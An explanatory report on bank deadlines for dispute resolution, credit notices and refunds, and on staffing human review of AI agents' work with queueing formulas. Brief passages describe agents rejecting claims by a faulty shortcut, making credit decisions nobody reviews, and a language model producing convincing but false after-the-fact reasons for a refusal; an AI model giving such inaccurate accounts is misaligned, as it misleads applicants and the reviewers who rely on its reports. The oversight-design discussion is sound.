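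The most contentious disputes concern unauthorised transfers, which the CFPB's *Electronic Fund Transfers FAQs* define as transfers that someone other than the consumer starts without actual authority and that do not benefit the consumer. A transfer is unauthorised if a caller posing as the bank tricks a customer into revealing a login code and then moves the money. The definition does not cover a transfer that the caller persuades the customer to send, because the customer started it. An agent or reviewer therefore has to establish who started the transfer, which the payment record alone may not show.

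### A dispute from 1 March to 27 April

Suppose a customer phones on Monday 1 March 2027 to report an unauthorised $2,000 ACH debit. The bank is open on weekdays and takes all the time Regulation E allows.

| Date in 2027 | What the bank must have done by the end of the day |
|---|---|
| Monday 15 March (business day 10) | Decided the dispute, or given provisional credit |
| Wednesday 17 March | Told the customer the amount and date of the credit |
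| Thursday 15 April (calendar day 45) | Decided whether an error occurred |
| Friday 16 April | Corrected the error, if it found one on 15 April |
| Tuesday 20 April | Reported the result to the customer |
| Tuesday 27 April | If it rejected the claim and gave notice of the debit on 20 April, honoured certain payments from the account until now |

The deadlines for the last steps run from the bank's decision, so an early decision brings them forward. If the bank finds on Thursday 4 March that the debit was unauthorised, it must correct the account by Friday 5 March and report the result by Tuesday 9 March.

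The US Code's *§1693f. Error resolution* (2020) appears to require the bank to report its result within the original ten business days, while Regulation E allows three more. A separate section of the US Code protects a bank that follows the regulation in good faith.

Some transfers have longer limits. The dates below assume the same notice on 1 March.

| Disputed transfer | Decide or give credit within | Decide after giving credit within |
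|---|---|---|
| Most transfers | 10 business days (15 March) | 45 days (15 April) |
| Debit card payment to a merchant | 10 business days (15 March) | 90 days (30 May) |
| Transfer started outside the United States | 10 business days (15 March) | 90 days (30 May) |
| Transfer within 30 days after the first deposit to a new account | 20 business days (29 March) | 90 days (30 May) |

The shorter limit is in business days and the longer one is in calendar days, so software that applies one method to both will get a date wrong. In this example, 30 May is a Sunday and the next day is a public holiday. Section 1005.11 has no provision moving the deadline to the next business day, so reviewers who work on weekdays should finish by Friday 28 May.

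The CFPB does not appear to be planning to change these limits. The Regulation E items on the regulatory agenda it released in July 2026 concern prepaid accounts and the information that customers receive about money transfers abroad (Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor, 2026). However, the agenda shows only what the agency intends to do, and it was already months late when it came out.

### How provisional credit gives reviewers more time

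Provisional credit lets a customer who has lost $2,000 pay for rent or food while the bank investigates. The bank puts the disputed amount back in the account, with interest if the account earns it, before making its final decision. The bank may hold back up to $50 if it has a reasonable basis for believing the transfer was unauthorised and has met the regulation's conditions for making the customer bear part of the loss.

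Reviewers who work eight hours a day have 80 working hours between 2 and 15 March. If the bank gives the credit, they have until 15 April, for a total of 264 working hours.

The regulation allows the longer period if the bank "is unable to complete its investigation within 10 business days", but it does not specify whether a shortage of reviewers counts. The statute has no such condition and lets the bank give provisional credit instead of deciding within ten days. So a bank with a backlog can probably use the extension, although it still has to investigate promptly.

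If the bank's money costs 4% a year, gaining this time by lending the customer $2,000 from 15 March to 15 April costs about $6.80. The bank could lose much more if it later rejects the claim and the customer has already spent the money. For example, using invented percentages, if 30% of credited claims proved unfounded and the bank failed to recover the money in a quarter of those, it would lose an average of $150 per $2,000 claim. Any similar figures would make the credit a poor substitute for deciding simple cases within ten days.

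The bank has to give the credit even to a customer it distrusts. In *ABA Regulatory Policy and Compliance Inbox* (Callaway, 2025), a compliance specialist at the American Bankers Association explains that the regulation makes no exception when a bank closes an account for fraud during the investigation. The bank could reopen the account, but the customer would probably withdraw the money. It could instead send the customer a cheque, which Callaway considers even riskier.

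If the bank rejects the claim, it can take back the provisional credit without going to court. It can debit the account at once and notify the customer, but for five business days it then has to honour any cheques and preauthorised payments it would have paid with the credit still in place, without charging for any overdraft the debit causes. Alternatively, it can notify the customer first and debit the account five business days later.

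### Which approvals can wait

An agent handling the $2,000 dispute might draft a rejection, draft a decision in the customer's favour, or prepare the provisional credit. A bank could require human approval for each, but a delay has different consequences in each case.

A human reviewer contributes most when the bank rejects a claim. If a customer reports a transfer as unauthorised, the bank has to prove that the customer authorised it (Benton, 2025, *Error Resolution Procedures Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act and Regulation E*). The bank cannot reject the claim without a reasonable investigation, which means checking relevant information beyond the payment instruction, such as the account's recent history and whether the payee is far from where the customer normally spends money.

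The CFPB's FAQs describe a 2019 order against a financial institution that summarily denied disputes if the customer had paid the same merchant before, without considering other relevant information such as the customer's statement that the transfer was unauthorised. An agent could easily learn or apply the same shortcut, because an earlier payment is evidence that the customer knows the merchant, but it does not prove that the customer authorised the disputed one. A reviewer should also stop any draft that rejects a claim because the customer was careless, because under Regulation E even writing the PIN on the card does not increase the customer's share of the loss.

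If the agent finishes its draft rejection on 3 March, the reviewer has until 15 March to approve it. If the bank gives provisional credit by then, the reviewer has until 15 April, and the customer can use the money in the meantime.

A decision in the customer's favour needs less scrutiny, because the bank may correct the account without investigating at all. It could let an agent settle a $30 dispute alone if a review would cost more than that. Larger amounts are riskier because once the bank has told the customer that a provisional credit is final, it generally cannot take the money back, even if it later learns that the merchant had already refunded the customer. An agent that sends the wrong standard letter could make a temporary $2,000 credit permanent.

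Delayed review also makes the correction deadline uncertain. The bank has one business day to correct an error after determining that it occurred. Suppose the agent concludes on Thursday 4 March that the transfer was unauthorised, and a reviewer agrees on Thursday 11 March. The correction is due on 12 March if the reviewer made the determination, but on 5 March if the agent did. Regulation E does not specify which applies. The bank has a better argument for the later date if its procedures treat the agent's output as a recommendation and the reviewer can reject it in practice. If reviewers approve every draft unchanged, a customer could argue that the agent makes the determination.

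Waiting for approval of the provisional credit is the most dangerous of the three delays. The bank can take the longer period only if it gives the credit on time, and a missing credit is one of the conditions for triple damages. Human approval also adds little, because the amount is normally the one the customer disputed, the exceptions are few, and the bank can recover a mistaken credit by rejecting the claim later, if the money is still there. Holding a credit that is ready on 12 March until a manager approves it on 16 March does far more harm than issuing it unchecked.

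A bank can still have someone review the credits that software is most likely to get wrong, such as those on new accounts or those that should include interest. The review should happen well before the tenth business day, and the credit should go out on time if nobody has objected.

### What Federal Reserve examiners found

In *Error Resolution Under Regulation E*, Sonbuchner (2025), a senior examiner at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, describes violations that Federal Reserve examiners have seen. The article gives no figures for how often they occur.

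Several of the violations delay the start of an investigation. A bank may not make the customer do any of the following before it begins:

- visit a branch to fill in a form
- try to settle the matter with the merchant
- supply a notarised statement
- file a police report

An agent that collects documents could build the same violation into its workflow. If it passes a case to a reviewer only when every field is complete, a missing police report will delay the case. An agent can also help by starting to gather the bank's own records minutes after the customer calls.

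Examiners also found banks that investigated for more than ten business days without giving provisional credit, gave it late, or left out the interest. Sonbuchner suggests that compliance officers check the log of extended investigations for cases without a credit. A bank that uses agents could run that check every day and find missing credits while there is still time to act, rather than months later.

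When rejecting claims, some banks failed to explain their findings in writing or to tell customers that they could ask for the documents behind the decision. In other cases, the letter did not match what the bank did with the credit. For example, a bank might write that it would debit the account in five business days when its system debited it immediately. A reviewer who reads only the agent's letter would miss the mismatch, because the letter can be correct for a different procedure.

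When banks corrected errors, they sometimes left out lost interest or fees the errors had caused. If the $2,000 debit also led to a $35 overdraft fee, a full correction includes the $35. Finding such fees can require checking the transactions around the disputed one, which is tedious for a person but well suited to an agent.

Examiners also saw banks confuse the 60-day limit for reporting an error with the limits on the customer's liability. If a customer misses the reporting limit, the bank no longer has to follow the investigation procedure or its deadlines, but the liability rules still apply. An agent that automatically rejects every late claim would therefore wrongly reject some of them. In Sonbuchner's example, a customer waits almost four months to report a lost card and $1,800 of unauthorised payments. The customer is liable for $1,300, and the bank owes the remaining $500.

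Both Sonbuchner and Benton recommend testing a sample of rejected claims to see whether staff looked at all the relevant records and met the burden of proof. This is a form of review after execution.

### What a missed deadline can cost

A customer who sues successfully can recover any actual loss, an additional $100 to $1,000, and legal costs. In a class action, the US Code caps the additional amount at $500,000 or 1% of the bank's net worth, whichever is lower, but does not cap actual losses. Customers have one year from the violation to sue. Courts consider how often the bank broke the rules and whether it did so intentionally, so a backlog that recurs every month is worse for the bank than a single late case.

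Actual damages triple if the bank did not give provisional credit within the ten-day period and either failed to investigate in good faith or had no reasonable basis for believing that the account was correct. They also triple if the bank "knowingly and willfully" rejected a claim when the evidence could not reasonably support the rejection.

A late credit alone therefore does not triple the damages. If the bank has investigated the $2,000 debit properly and has good reason to think the customer made it, it should not owe triple damages. If the claim is still unopened on 16 March, the bank has neither credited the customer nor investigated. On an actual loss of $2,000, the customer could then claim $6,000, plus the $100 to $1,000 in statutory damages and legal costs.

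An agent that clears the queue by rejecting claims quickly could expose the bank to the same damages as leaving them unopened. Suppose the agent rejects the claim on 2 March after checking only that the customer had used the merchant before. The bank will give no credit because it considers the case closed, and a court might find that the bank never investigated in good faith.

The bank is not liable if it proves that the violation was unintentional and resulted from a genuine error despite procedures reasonably designed to prevent it. A software fault that dropped one case from the queue might qualify, but a delay caused by a queue that the bank knew was too long probably would not. The bank also avoids liability if, before the customer sues, it admits the failure to the customer, corrects the account and pays the actual damages. This gives it a strong reason to look for missed deadlines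 itself.

Criminal penalties exist too, of up to $5,000 and one year in prison, but only for people who break the rules knowingly and willfully.

### The next-day refund in the EU and the UK

European law gives reviewers much less time than US law. Article 73 of PSD2 requires a bank to refund an unauthorised payment immediately, and at the latest by the end of the business day after it notices the payment or learns of it from the customer. The UK's regulation 76 sets the same outer limit. A customer who reports an unauthorised payment at 10:00 on Monday 1 March 2027 should have the money by the end of Tuesday. Reviewers who work from 09:00 to 17:00 therefore have 15 hours at most. In the United States, they would have about 87 hours before the bank has to decide or give provisional credit.

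The bank may withhold the refund if it has reasonable grounds to suspect fraud and reports them to the national authority. In October 2026, the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, ruled in *Judgment of the Court in Case C-70/25* that this is the only exception. In that case, a customer of a Polish bank followed a link from a supposed buyer and entered her login details on a copy of the bank's website. The thief took about €700. The customer told the bank the next day, but it refused a refund because it considered her grossly negligent.

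The court held that the bank had to refund her first. It could then seek the money from her if it proved that her gross negligence had caused the loss. UK courts do not have to follow the ruling, but the UK rule implements the same directive and contains a similar exception for suspected fraud.

A human reviewer could easily spend a week deciding whether a customer was grossly negligent, weighing how convincing the false website was and what the bank had told its customers. Under the ruling, the bank does that review after the refund. Chambers' *Refund first, argue later*, a commentary from before the judgment, explains that the bank may continue its internal investigation but can no longer make payment conditional on it. The reviewer still has to decide by the next business day whether the customer authorised the payment and whether there are grounds to suspect the customer of fraud, and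 the bank does not have such grounds just because nobody has opened the case.

An EU refund therefore works somewhat like provisional credit, but is harder for the bank to recover. In the *Advocate General's Opinion in Case C-70/25* (2026), an adviser to the Court of Justice of the European Union stated that a bank must take legal action if the customer refuses to repay. A US bank that rejects a claim can instead debit the account after giving the required notice. A lawsuit over €700 may well cost more than it recovers, so an EU bank that refunds a negligent customer will often have to accept the loss.

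The EU's planned Payment Services Regulation will give banks more time to handle one type of fraud, in which a criminal posing as the customer's bank manipulates the customer into paying. Parliament's economic committee approved the text on 1 December 2026, and the final vote is due on 14 December, according to The Portugal Brief's *Victims of Fake Bank Calls Would Get Their Money Back* (2026). The bank will have 15 business days to refund the customer or explain in writing why it refuses. It may refuse if it has objectively justified reasons to suspect fraud or gross negligence by the customer, but must first invite the customer to explain what happened.

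Those 15 days will start only when the bank has received both the customer's notice and a police report. A US bank that waited for a police report before investigating an unauthorised transfer would violate Regulation E.

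## Deadlines for telling applicants about credit decisions

A US bank generally has 30 days to tell a credit applicant its decision. The limit comes from Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 (ECOA), a law against discrimination in lending. If the bank refuses, it also has to explain why. A 1976 Senate report, quoted in Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act*, argued that lenders would stop discriminating only if they knew they had to explain their decisions. A reviewer therefore has to check both the agent's decision and its reasons before the bank sends the notice.

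### The notice periods

Regulation B calls an unfavourable credit decision an adverse action. According to Consumer Finance Monitor's *ECOA and FCRA Adverse Action Notice Overview*, this includes refusing to give credit on roughly the terms requested, refusing a customer's application for a higher limit, and closing an account. It also includes worsening an account's terms, unless the change affects all or nearly all accounts of that class.

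The CFPB's *§ 1002.9 Notifications* sets these periods:

| Situation | Notice due within | When the time starts |
|---|---|---|
| Completed application, whatever the decision | 30 days | When the application is complete |
| Adverse action on an incomplete application | 30 days | When the bank takes the action |
| Adverse action on an existing account | 30 days | When the bank takes the action |
| Counteroffer that the applicant does not accept | 90 days | When the bank tells the applicant about the counteroffer |

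These are calendar days, and section 1002.9 does not extend a period that ends on a weekend. The bank meets the deadline if it mails or delivers the notice by the last day, even if a mailed notice arrives later.

A counteroffer is an offer of credit on different terms, such as $15,000 when the applicant asked for $20,000. The bank must make it within 30 days of the completed application. If the applicant does not accept it, the bank must send a refusal notice within 90 days of the counteroffer. The bank can avoid the second deadline, and have one fewer document to review, by putting the counteroffer and the refusal of the original request in one letter.

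### A new application

An application is complete once the bank has all the information it normally considers. If a bank always obtains a credit report before deciding, the 30 days start when it receives the report. A reviewer's approval is part of the decision, not information about the applicant, so the bank cannot treat an application as incomplete just because no one has reviewed it.

If a loan application is complete on Monday 1 March 2027, the notice is due by Wednesday 31 March. The agent's assessment, the human review and the drafting of the letter all have to fit into that period. If the agent finishes on 1 March and the bank needs one business day to prepare and mail the letter, the reviewer has until the end of Tuesday 30 March, which is 21 working days, or 168 hours for a team that works eight hours a day.

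If the application arrives on 1 March without the payslips the bank normally requires, the bank can send a notice of incompleteness. The notice must be in writing, list the missing information, give the applicant a reasonable time to provide it, and warn that the bank will otherwise stop considering the application. The bank must send it within 30 days of receiving the application, so by 31 March. The bank can phone for the payslips first, but if they do not arrive, it must still send a written notice by that date.

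If the applicant provides the payslips on 15 March, within the time allowed, and nothing else is missing, the bank has another 30 days, until 14 April. If the applicant doesn't reply in time, the bank has no further duty to notify them. An agent can spot missing payslips within minutes, but a mistaken request could end a valid application if the applicant ignores it. A quick human check of unusual requests is therefore worthwhile, and the bank has plenty of time for it.

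A bank with a backlog cannot restart the 30 days by asking for a document it does not normally use. It must also be diligent in collecting the information it needs. If it already has enough information to decide, it cannot give "incomplete application" as the reason for refusing.

A bank that takes adverse action on an incomplete application has 30 days from that action to notify the applicant, but this seems to give reviewers extra time only when the applicant cannot supply the missing information. If the applicant could supply it, the bank must send either its decision or a notice of incompleteness within 30 days of receiving the application.

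### An application nobody meant to accept

Consumer Compliance Outlook explains that a bank's response determines whether a customer's enquiry about loans becomes an application. If the bank's chat agent describes general lending policies, the bank does not have to send a notice. If the agent evaluates the customer's information and says the bank would refuse a mortgage because of a past bankruptcy, the bank has denied an application and must send a notice.

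The agent has then made a credit decision that no reviewer knows about, and the 30 days may pass before anyone opens a case. A bank can prevent this by limiting the agent to general information, or by having software open a case whenever the agent tells a customer they would not qualify.

### An existing account

For an existing account, the notice period starts only when the bank acts, so time spent on human review doesn't count against it. Suppose an agent finds on Monday 1 March that a credit card customer who has never missed a payment has taken on large debts elsewhere. It recommends cutting the customer's limit from $10,000 to $4,000. A reviewer approves the cut on Monday 22 March, and the bank makes it that day. The notice is due by Wednesday 21 April, 30 days after the cut and 51 days after the agent's recommendation.

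Waiting can still be expensive, because a customer who has used $4,000 of the limit could borrow another $6,000 while the recommendation waits for approval. The bank might therefore let the agent cut the limit at once and review the decision afterwards. The notice would then be due by 31 March, and a person could check both the decision and the letter before the bank mailed it. But if the reviewer reversed the cut on 10 March, the customer would have had the lower limit for nine days, and some payments might have been declined. Section 1002.9 contains no exception for an action that the bank later reverses, so it is safer to send a notice anyway.

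A customer's request for a higher credit limit is an application. The 30 days start when the application is complete, and human review takes up part of that time.

### Business applicants

Businesses with revenue of up to $1 million in the previous financial year get the same 30 days as consumers, although the bank can tell them its decision orally. The bank only has to tell larger businesses its decision within a "reasonable time". It must give them written reasons only if they ask in writing within 60 days of hearing the decision.

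Under the CFPB's official interpretation, *Comment for 1002.9*, notice within the ordinary periods is always reasonable. A bank that needs six weeks to review a complicated $20 million loan may still comply, but it would have to justify the time.

### Why a reviewer may have to change the letter

A refusal notice must give the specific principal reasons, or tell the applicant how to obtain them. It is not enough to write that the applicant failed the bank's internal standards or did not reach the required credit score. The bank doesn't have to explain how a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of residence" can be sufficient. But the reasons must be the ones that actually led to the decision. When a bank combines a scoring model with human judgement, the official interpretation specifies where they come from:

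| How the bank reached its refusal | Where the reasons must come from |
|---|---|
| The applicant failed the scoring stage | The factors in the score |
| The applicant passed the scoring stage, but a reviewer refused | The factors the reviewer considered |
| The score was borderline, and a reviewer then refused | Both |

A reviewer who agrees with the agent's refusal may therefore still have to change the letter. Suppose the application from 1 March reaches a reviewer at 15:00 on 31 March, with a draft refusal that cites late payments. The reviewer finds that somebody with a similar name made the late payments, but that the applicant's income is too low for the loan. The refusal stands, but the reason in the letter is wrong. If the day's last post leaves at 17:00, the bank has two hours to correct, check and mail the letter. If the reviewer would rather offer a smaller loan, the bank has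 to settle its terms in the same two hours.

The bank can give itself more time to write the reasons, but not to make the decision. It can send a refusal notice on 31 March telling the applicant that they have 60 days to ask for the reasons. An applicant who asks on 30 May must receive them by 29 June. The bank should still record the reasons when it decides, because a language model asked in June to explain a March refusal could produce a convincing reason that had not affected the decision.

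How these rules apply is less clear when a language model assesses an application itself instead of passing on a score. Regulation B treats a credit system as judgemental unless it meets statistical standards, which such an agent might not meet. For judgemental systems, the interpretation requires reasons based on what "the person making the decision" reviewed. If the reviewer only glances at the agent's summary, it is hard to tell who made the decision or what they reviewed. The bank has a clearer record if the reviewer notes which facts they relied on.

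### The Fair Credit Reporting Act notice

The Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) requires a second notice if the bank rejects a consumer's application at least partly because of a credit report. The notice must name the agency that supplied the report, include the credit score if the bank used one, and explain that the consumer can get a free copy of the report and dispute mistakes. According to Consumer Finance Monitor, the FCRA sets no specific deadline for this notice. Banks can combine it with the Regulation B notice, in which case Regulation B's timing applies to both.

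The combined letter must still give the bank's own reasons for its decision. A list of the main factors that lowered the applicant's credit score does not satisfy Regulation B. For a joint application, Regulation B requires the bank to notify only one applicant, but the FCRA requires it to notify every consumer it refuses because of a credit report.

The notice also depends on the source of the information. PYMNTS's *Fed’s AI Warning Puts Banks’ Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026) gives the example of a refused borrower's rental history. The bank must send an FCRA notice for using the record if the agent obtained it from a credit reporting agency, but not if the applicant uploaded it. A reviewer who adds a reason based on such a record may therefore have to add an FCRA notice to the letter, so the agent should record where it found each fact.

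Crosman (2026) reports in *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* that, from 1 January 2027, Colorado will also require banks to disclose their use of AI in decisions that affect customers. Banks will have to show refused applicants all the data the AI used and give them a way to correct it. Reviewers will probably have to look again at some refused applications after these corrections.

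### What changed in July 2026

The amendments to Regulation B that took effect on 21 July 2026 did not change the notice periods or the required content. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* describes three changes:

- The regulation no longer treats a neutral lending policy as discriminatory because of its effects alone.
- The ban on discouraging people from applying is narrower.
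- Lenders face new limits on special credit programmes for disadvantaged groups.

The amendments in the CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) do not change section 1002.9. The document also confirms that a bank must still notify people it turns down for a special credit programme.

Reviewers may now have less reason under Regulation B to look for unintended differences between groups, but Cooley warns that state laws and the Fair Housing Act may still prohibit policies that cause them.

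At least two lawsuits challenge the amendments. The National Fair Housing Alliance began the first with its *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026). Rouzer (2026) reports in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* that the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association filed another on 29 October. A win in either case would not change the 30-day deadline, because the amendments did not affect it.

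### Withdrawn guidance on AI

The CFPB withdrew its two circulars on AI and adverse action on 12 May 2025, along with a 2022 opinion on changes to existing credit accounts, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance*. Under Circular 2022-03, lenders could not use complex algorithms if this left them unable to give specific and accurate reasons for adverse action, according to the ABA Banking Journal's *CFPB to lenders* (2022). Circular 2023-03 covered the use of the regulation's sample forms.

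The CFPB withdrew 67 documents that day. The SBA Office of Advocacy's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions* (2025) notes that the withdrawals were not necessarily final, so some of the guidance could return.

The CFPB probably did not issue the "Circular 2026-03" of 5 May 2026 described in a trade press column, *CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices* (Liput, 2026). The circular it describes closely resembles the withdrawn Circular 2022-03. No such circular appears in *CFPB Rule Summaries*, a list kept by NASCUS, an association of state credit union supervisors, though the list mainly covers rules. A new circular would also fit poorly with the CFPB's policy, set out in the *Semi-Annual Report of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau*, of avoiding guidance unless it is necessary and reduces the burden on firms.

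The withdrawals change little for a bank using an agent, because the duty to give specific and accurate reasons comes from Regulation B and its official interpretation. Both remain in force and make no exception for AI.

### A much looser limit than a payment cut-off

Regulation B rarely prevents a person from reviewing a credit decision. The example allows 168 working hours for review, compared with 40 minutes for the late CHAPS payment and four minutes for the payroll file. The regulation sets no limit on how long a bank can spend reviewing a cut to an existing account before making it.

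To compete, lenders usually have to answer much sooner than the law requires. Someone buying a car may borrow from whichever lender answers first, and a house buyer may lose the property long before the 30 days are over.

The long legal period can also hide a backlog. If reviewers start falling behind on 1 March, the bank may not send its first late notice until April, when hundreds of other applications could be close to their deadlines. The bank would spot the problem weeks earlier by tracking the age of its oldest undecided application than by counting late notices.

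## How a review queue grows past the deadline

The CHAPS payment that reached the reviewer at 16:50 could wait only 35 minutes, whereas a credit application can wait days. Whether someone opens a payment in time depends mostly on how many items are ahead of it. A bank can predict the wait from a few easily counted figures using queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines.

### Arrivals, reviewers and utilisation

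Suppose a bank has six reviewers, and each takes five minutes on average to check an item. Each reviewer can then finish 12 items an hour (the service rate, μ), so the team of c = 6 has a capacity of cμ = 72 items an hour. The arrival rate, λ, is the number of items that reach the team in an hour.

Utilisation, ρ, is the arrival rate divided by the capacity:

**ρ = λ / (cμ)**

If 54 items arrive in an hour, utilisation is 54/72, or 75%. On average, 4.5 of the six reviewers are busy.

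The queue grows for as long as the figure stays above 100%, because work arrives faster than the team can finish it. Below 100%, the team can keep up over time, but some items still wait because arrivals are uneven. If nine payments arrive in the same minute, at least three have to wait, even if all six reviewers are free.

### The Erlang C formula

The usual way to calculate the chance of waiting is the Erlang C formula, named after a Danish engineer who studied telephone exchanges. It uses a = λ/μ, the average number of busy reviewers. (An exclamation mark denotes a factorial, so 4! = 4 × 3 × 2 × 1.)

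**F = 1 + a + a²/2! + … + a^(c−1)/(c−1)!**

**B = (a^c / c!) × 1/(1 − ρ)**

**Chance of waiting = B / (F + B)**

F is the sum of the relative likelihoods of all the situations in which at least one reviewer is free. B is the same sum for the situations in which every reviewer is busy and a new item has to wait. In *Proof of the Erlang C formula*, Herzog derives these likelihoods from a model in which the number of items rises by one with each arrival and falls by one with each completed review.

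Two more formulas give the length of the wait:

**Mean wait = chance of waiting / (cμ − λ)**

**Chance of waiting longer than t = chance of waiting × e^(−(cμ − λ)t)**

The term cμ − λ is the team's spare capacity. For a deadline, t in the last formula should be the review window minus the time the check takes, which is 35 minutes for the CHAPS payment. All three formulas are theorems, so they are exact whenever their assumptions hold.

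### A normal hour with six reviewers

With 54 arrivals an hour, a is 4.5, F is about 63.3 and B is about 46.1, so the chance that an item has to wait is 46.1/(63.3 + 46.1), or 42%. The team has spare capacity for 18 items an hour, so the mean wait is 0.42/18 of an hour, or about 1.4 minutes. About 2% of items wait longer than ten minutes, and about one in 86,000 waits longer than 35 minutes.

A bank could require human approval for every one of these payments and almost never miss a cut-off because of the queue. But the waits lengthen quickly as arrivals increase:

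| Arrivals an hour | Utilisation | Items that wait | Mean wait | Wait over 10 minutes | Wait over 35 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 54 | 75% | 42% | 1.4 minutes | 2% | 0.001% |
| 60 | 83% | 59% | 2.9 minutes | 8% | 0.05% |
| 66 | 92% | 78% | 7.8 minutes | 29% | 2.4% |
| 70 | 97% | 92% | 28 minutes | 66% | 29% |

Increasing arrivals by 22%, from 54 to 66, makes the mean wait more than five times as long. Waits are short at the lower rate because the reviewers are idle a quarter of the time, but a manager might see that idle time as a reason to give them more work.

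The number of reviewers also affects the wait, even when utilisation stays the same. One reviewer who receives nine items an hour is busy 75% of the time, like the team of six, but the mean wait is 15 minutes. With only one reviewer, a single long check delays every item behind it. A bank that sends all its sanctions questions to one specialist should calculate that specialist's queue separately.

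### Why the formula fails near a cut-off

Erlang C relies on these assumptions:

- Items arrive independently of each other, at a constant average rate.
- Review times follow an exponential distribution, in which many checks are short and a few are very long.
- Reviewers always take the item that has waited longest.
- Utilisation is below 100% and has stayed the same for long enough for the queue to settle.

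An afternoon cut-off can break all of these assumptions. Customers who want a payment to go through the same day have a reason to order it before the cut-off, so the arrival rate rises during the afternoon. Reviewers may hurry or review urgent payments first. The queue also has no time to settle. At 70 arrivals an hour, waits would take days of unchanged conditions to reach the lengths in the table, so a team that had this arrival rate for only an afternoon would have shorter waits.

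Agents may also deliver their work in batches. Suppose an agent finishes 30 repairs at once and each check takes exactly five minutes. The six reviewers take them in five rounds, so the last six payments wait 20 minutes before their checks begin, even if nothing else arrives that hour and utilisation is only 42%.

Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, use a standard approximation that allows for uneven arrivals and for other patterns of review times. For a single reviewer, it is:

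**Mean wait ≈ ρ/(1 − ρ) × (v₁ + v₂)/2 × mean review time**

Here v₁ measures how irregular the gaps between arrivals are, and v₂ measures how much review times vary. Each is the variance divided by the square of the mean, and each equals 1 under the Erlang C assumptions. If arrivals come in bursts and v₁ rises to 4 while v₂ stays at 1, the mean wait is 2.5 times the Erlang C figure. If arrivals are independent but every check takes the same time, v₂ is 0 and the mean wait is half the Erlang C figure. Erlang C can therefore underestimate or overestimate the wait. This approximation also requires utilisation below 100%, so a bank needs a different calculation for peaks that reach or exceed that level.

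### A peak that starts at 15:00

When arrivals exceed capacity, a simple count predicts the queue better than Erlang C:

**New backlog = old backlog + arrivals − capacity** (or zero, if the result is negative)

Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, uses this equation for patent offices, courts and journals that receive more AI-written submissions than their staff can review.

Suppose the six reviewers start the afternoon with no backlog. Items arrive at 90 an hour from 15:00, but the reviewers can handle only 72 an hour, so utilisation is 125% and the backlog grows by 18 items an hour. All the items are CHAPS payments, which must be in the system by 17:40. In this simplified example, approved payments are sent instantly and the bank sets no earlier cut-off for its customers.

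| Payment arrives | Payments waiting ahead of it | Wait | Review finishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15:40 | 12 | 10 minutes | 15:55 |
| 16:20 | 24 | 20 minutes | 16:45 |
| 17:00 | 36 | 30 minutes | 17:35 |
| 17:04 | 37 | 31 minutes | 17:40 |
| 17:20 | 42 | 35 minutes | 18:00 |
| 17:40 | 48 | 40 minutes | 18:25 |

If the reviewers take payments in order of arrival, those that arrive after about 17:04 miss the cut-off. At 90 an hour, 54 payments arrive in the last 36 minutes before the cut-off. Seven or eight of them arrive after 17:35 and would be too late even without a queue, because the check takes five minutes. The backlog makes the other 46 or so late.

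The figure of 54 is an average, and random variation in arrivals alone would often move the actual number by about 15 in either direction. If sending each payment took ten minutes, as in the earlier CHAPS example, the last safe arrival time would be 16:56 and about 66 payments would miss the cut-off.

As with credit notices, counting late payments gives no early warning, because none is late before 17:40. But the bank could have predicted the problem soon after 15:00, just by noticing that 90 payments an hour were arriving instead of 54. The cut-off is 160 minutes after the peak starts and each check takes five minutes, so the last payment that can be checked in time arrives (160 − 5) × 72/90 = 124 minutes after 15:00, at 17:04.

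The problem is also hard to see in daily averages. If 54 items an hour arrive from 09:00 to 15:00 and 90 an hour after that, the team receives 564 items by 17:40 and has capacity for 624. Average utilisation is 90%, so capacity looks sufficient, but reviewers cannot use idle time in the morning to check payments that arrive in the afternoon.

### Moving up the payments due that day

Some items in a bank's queue may be ordinary transfers with a D+1 deadline, which don't have to go out the same day. If reviewers take the items due that day first, fewer of them miss the cut-off. The table uses the same peak of 90 items an hour.

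| Share of items due that day | Miss the cut-off in order of arrival | Miss the cut-off if they go first | Saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 27 | 4 | 23 |
| 80% | 43 | 6 | 37 |
| 90% | 49 | 30 | 19 |
| 100% | 54 | 54 | 0 |

If half the items are due that day, 45 urgent items arrive each hour and the team can check 72. The urgent items hardly wait, and only the four or so that arrive in the last five minutes are too late. About 50 ordinary transfers are still unchecked at 17:40. The reviewers need about 42 minutes to check them the next morning, which leaves most of the day before they are due.

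When 80% of items are urgent, they arrive as fast as the team can check them. The calculation ignores random variation, so a few more than six would probably miss the cut-off. Above 80%, reordering helps less and less, because the team can finish only about 186 items by 17:40 in any order. If all 240 are due that day, moving one item up the queue pushes another past the cut-off.

To order the queue correctly, the software needs both the legal deadline and any date the bank has promised the customer.

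### A short mean wait can still miss the deadline

A bank could test its staffing by comparing the mean wait for a reviewer with the time available. *SARC* (Besanson, 2026) proposes a similar test as part of a design for controlling AI agents, in which software checks each action and passes some of them to a person. The test uses Erlang C to calculate the mean wait for that person, then compares it with the "reversibility window", the time before the cost of undoing the action starts to grow. If the wait is longer than the window, the bank needs more reviewers or a different rule for which actions they review.

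With blocking review, there is nothing to undo yet, so the relevant limit is the review window. In Besanson's example, when an AI purchasing agent tries to place an order of €50,000 or more, the software holds the order for up to ten minutes until one of two managers decides. The managers take six minutes per order on average and are busy about 42% of the time.

Erlang C gives a mean wait of 1.3 minutes for these figures, far below the ten-minute limit. But about 3.6% of orders would still be unopened after ten minutes. Once review time is included, about 26% would have no decision by then, because some reviews take much longer than six minutes. A bank should therefore calculate how many items will have a decision before their deadline, rather than rely on the mean wait.

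Besanson's software rejects an order if nobody decides in time. Automatic approval would let orders through unreviewed whenever the managers were busy. Rejection may be acceptable for a company's own purchases, since the agent can try again. But a bank in the EU or the UK generally cannot reject a customer's valid payment order just because its reviewers were busy.

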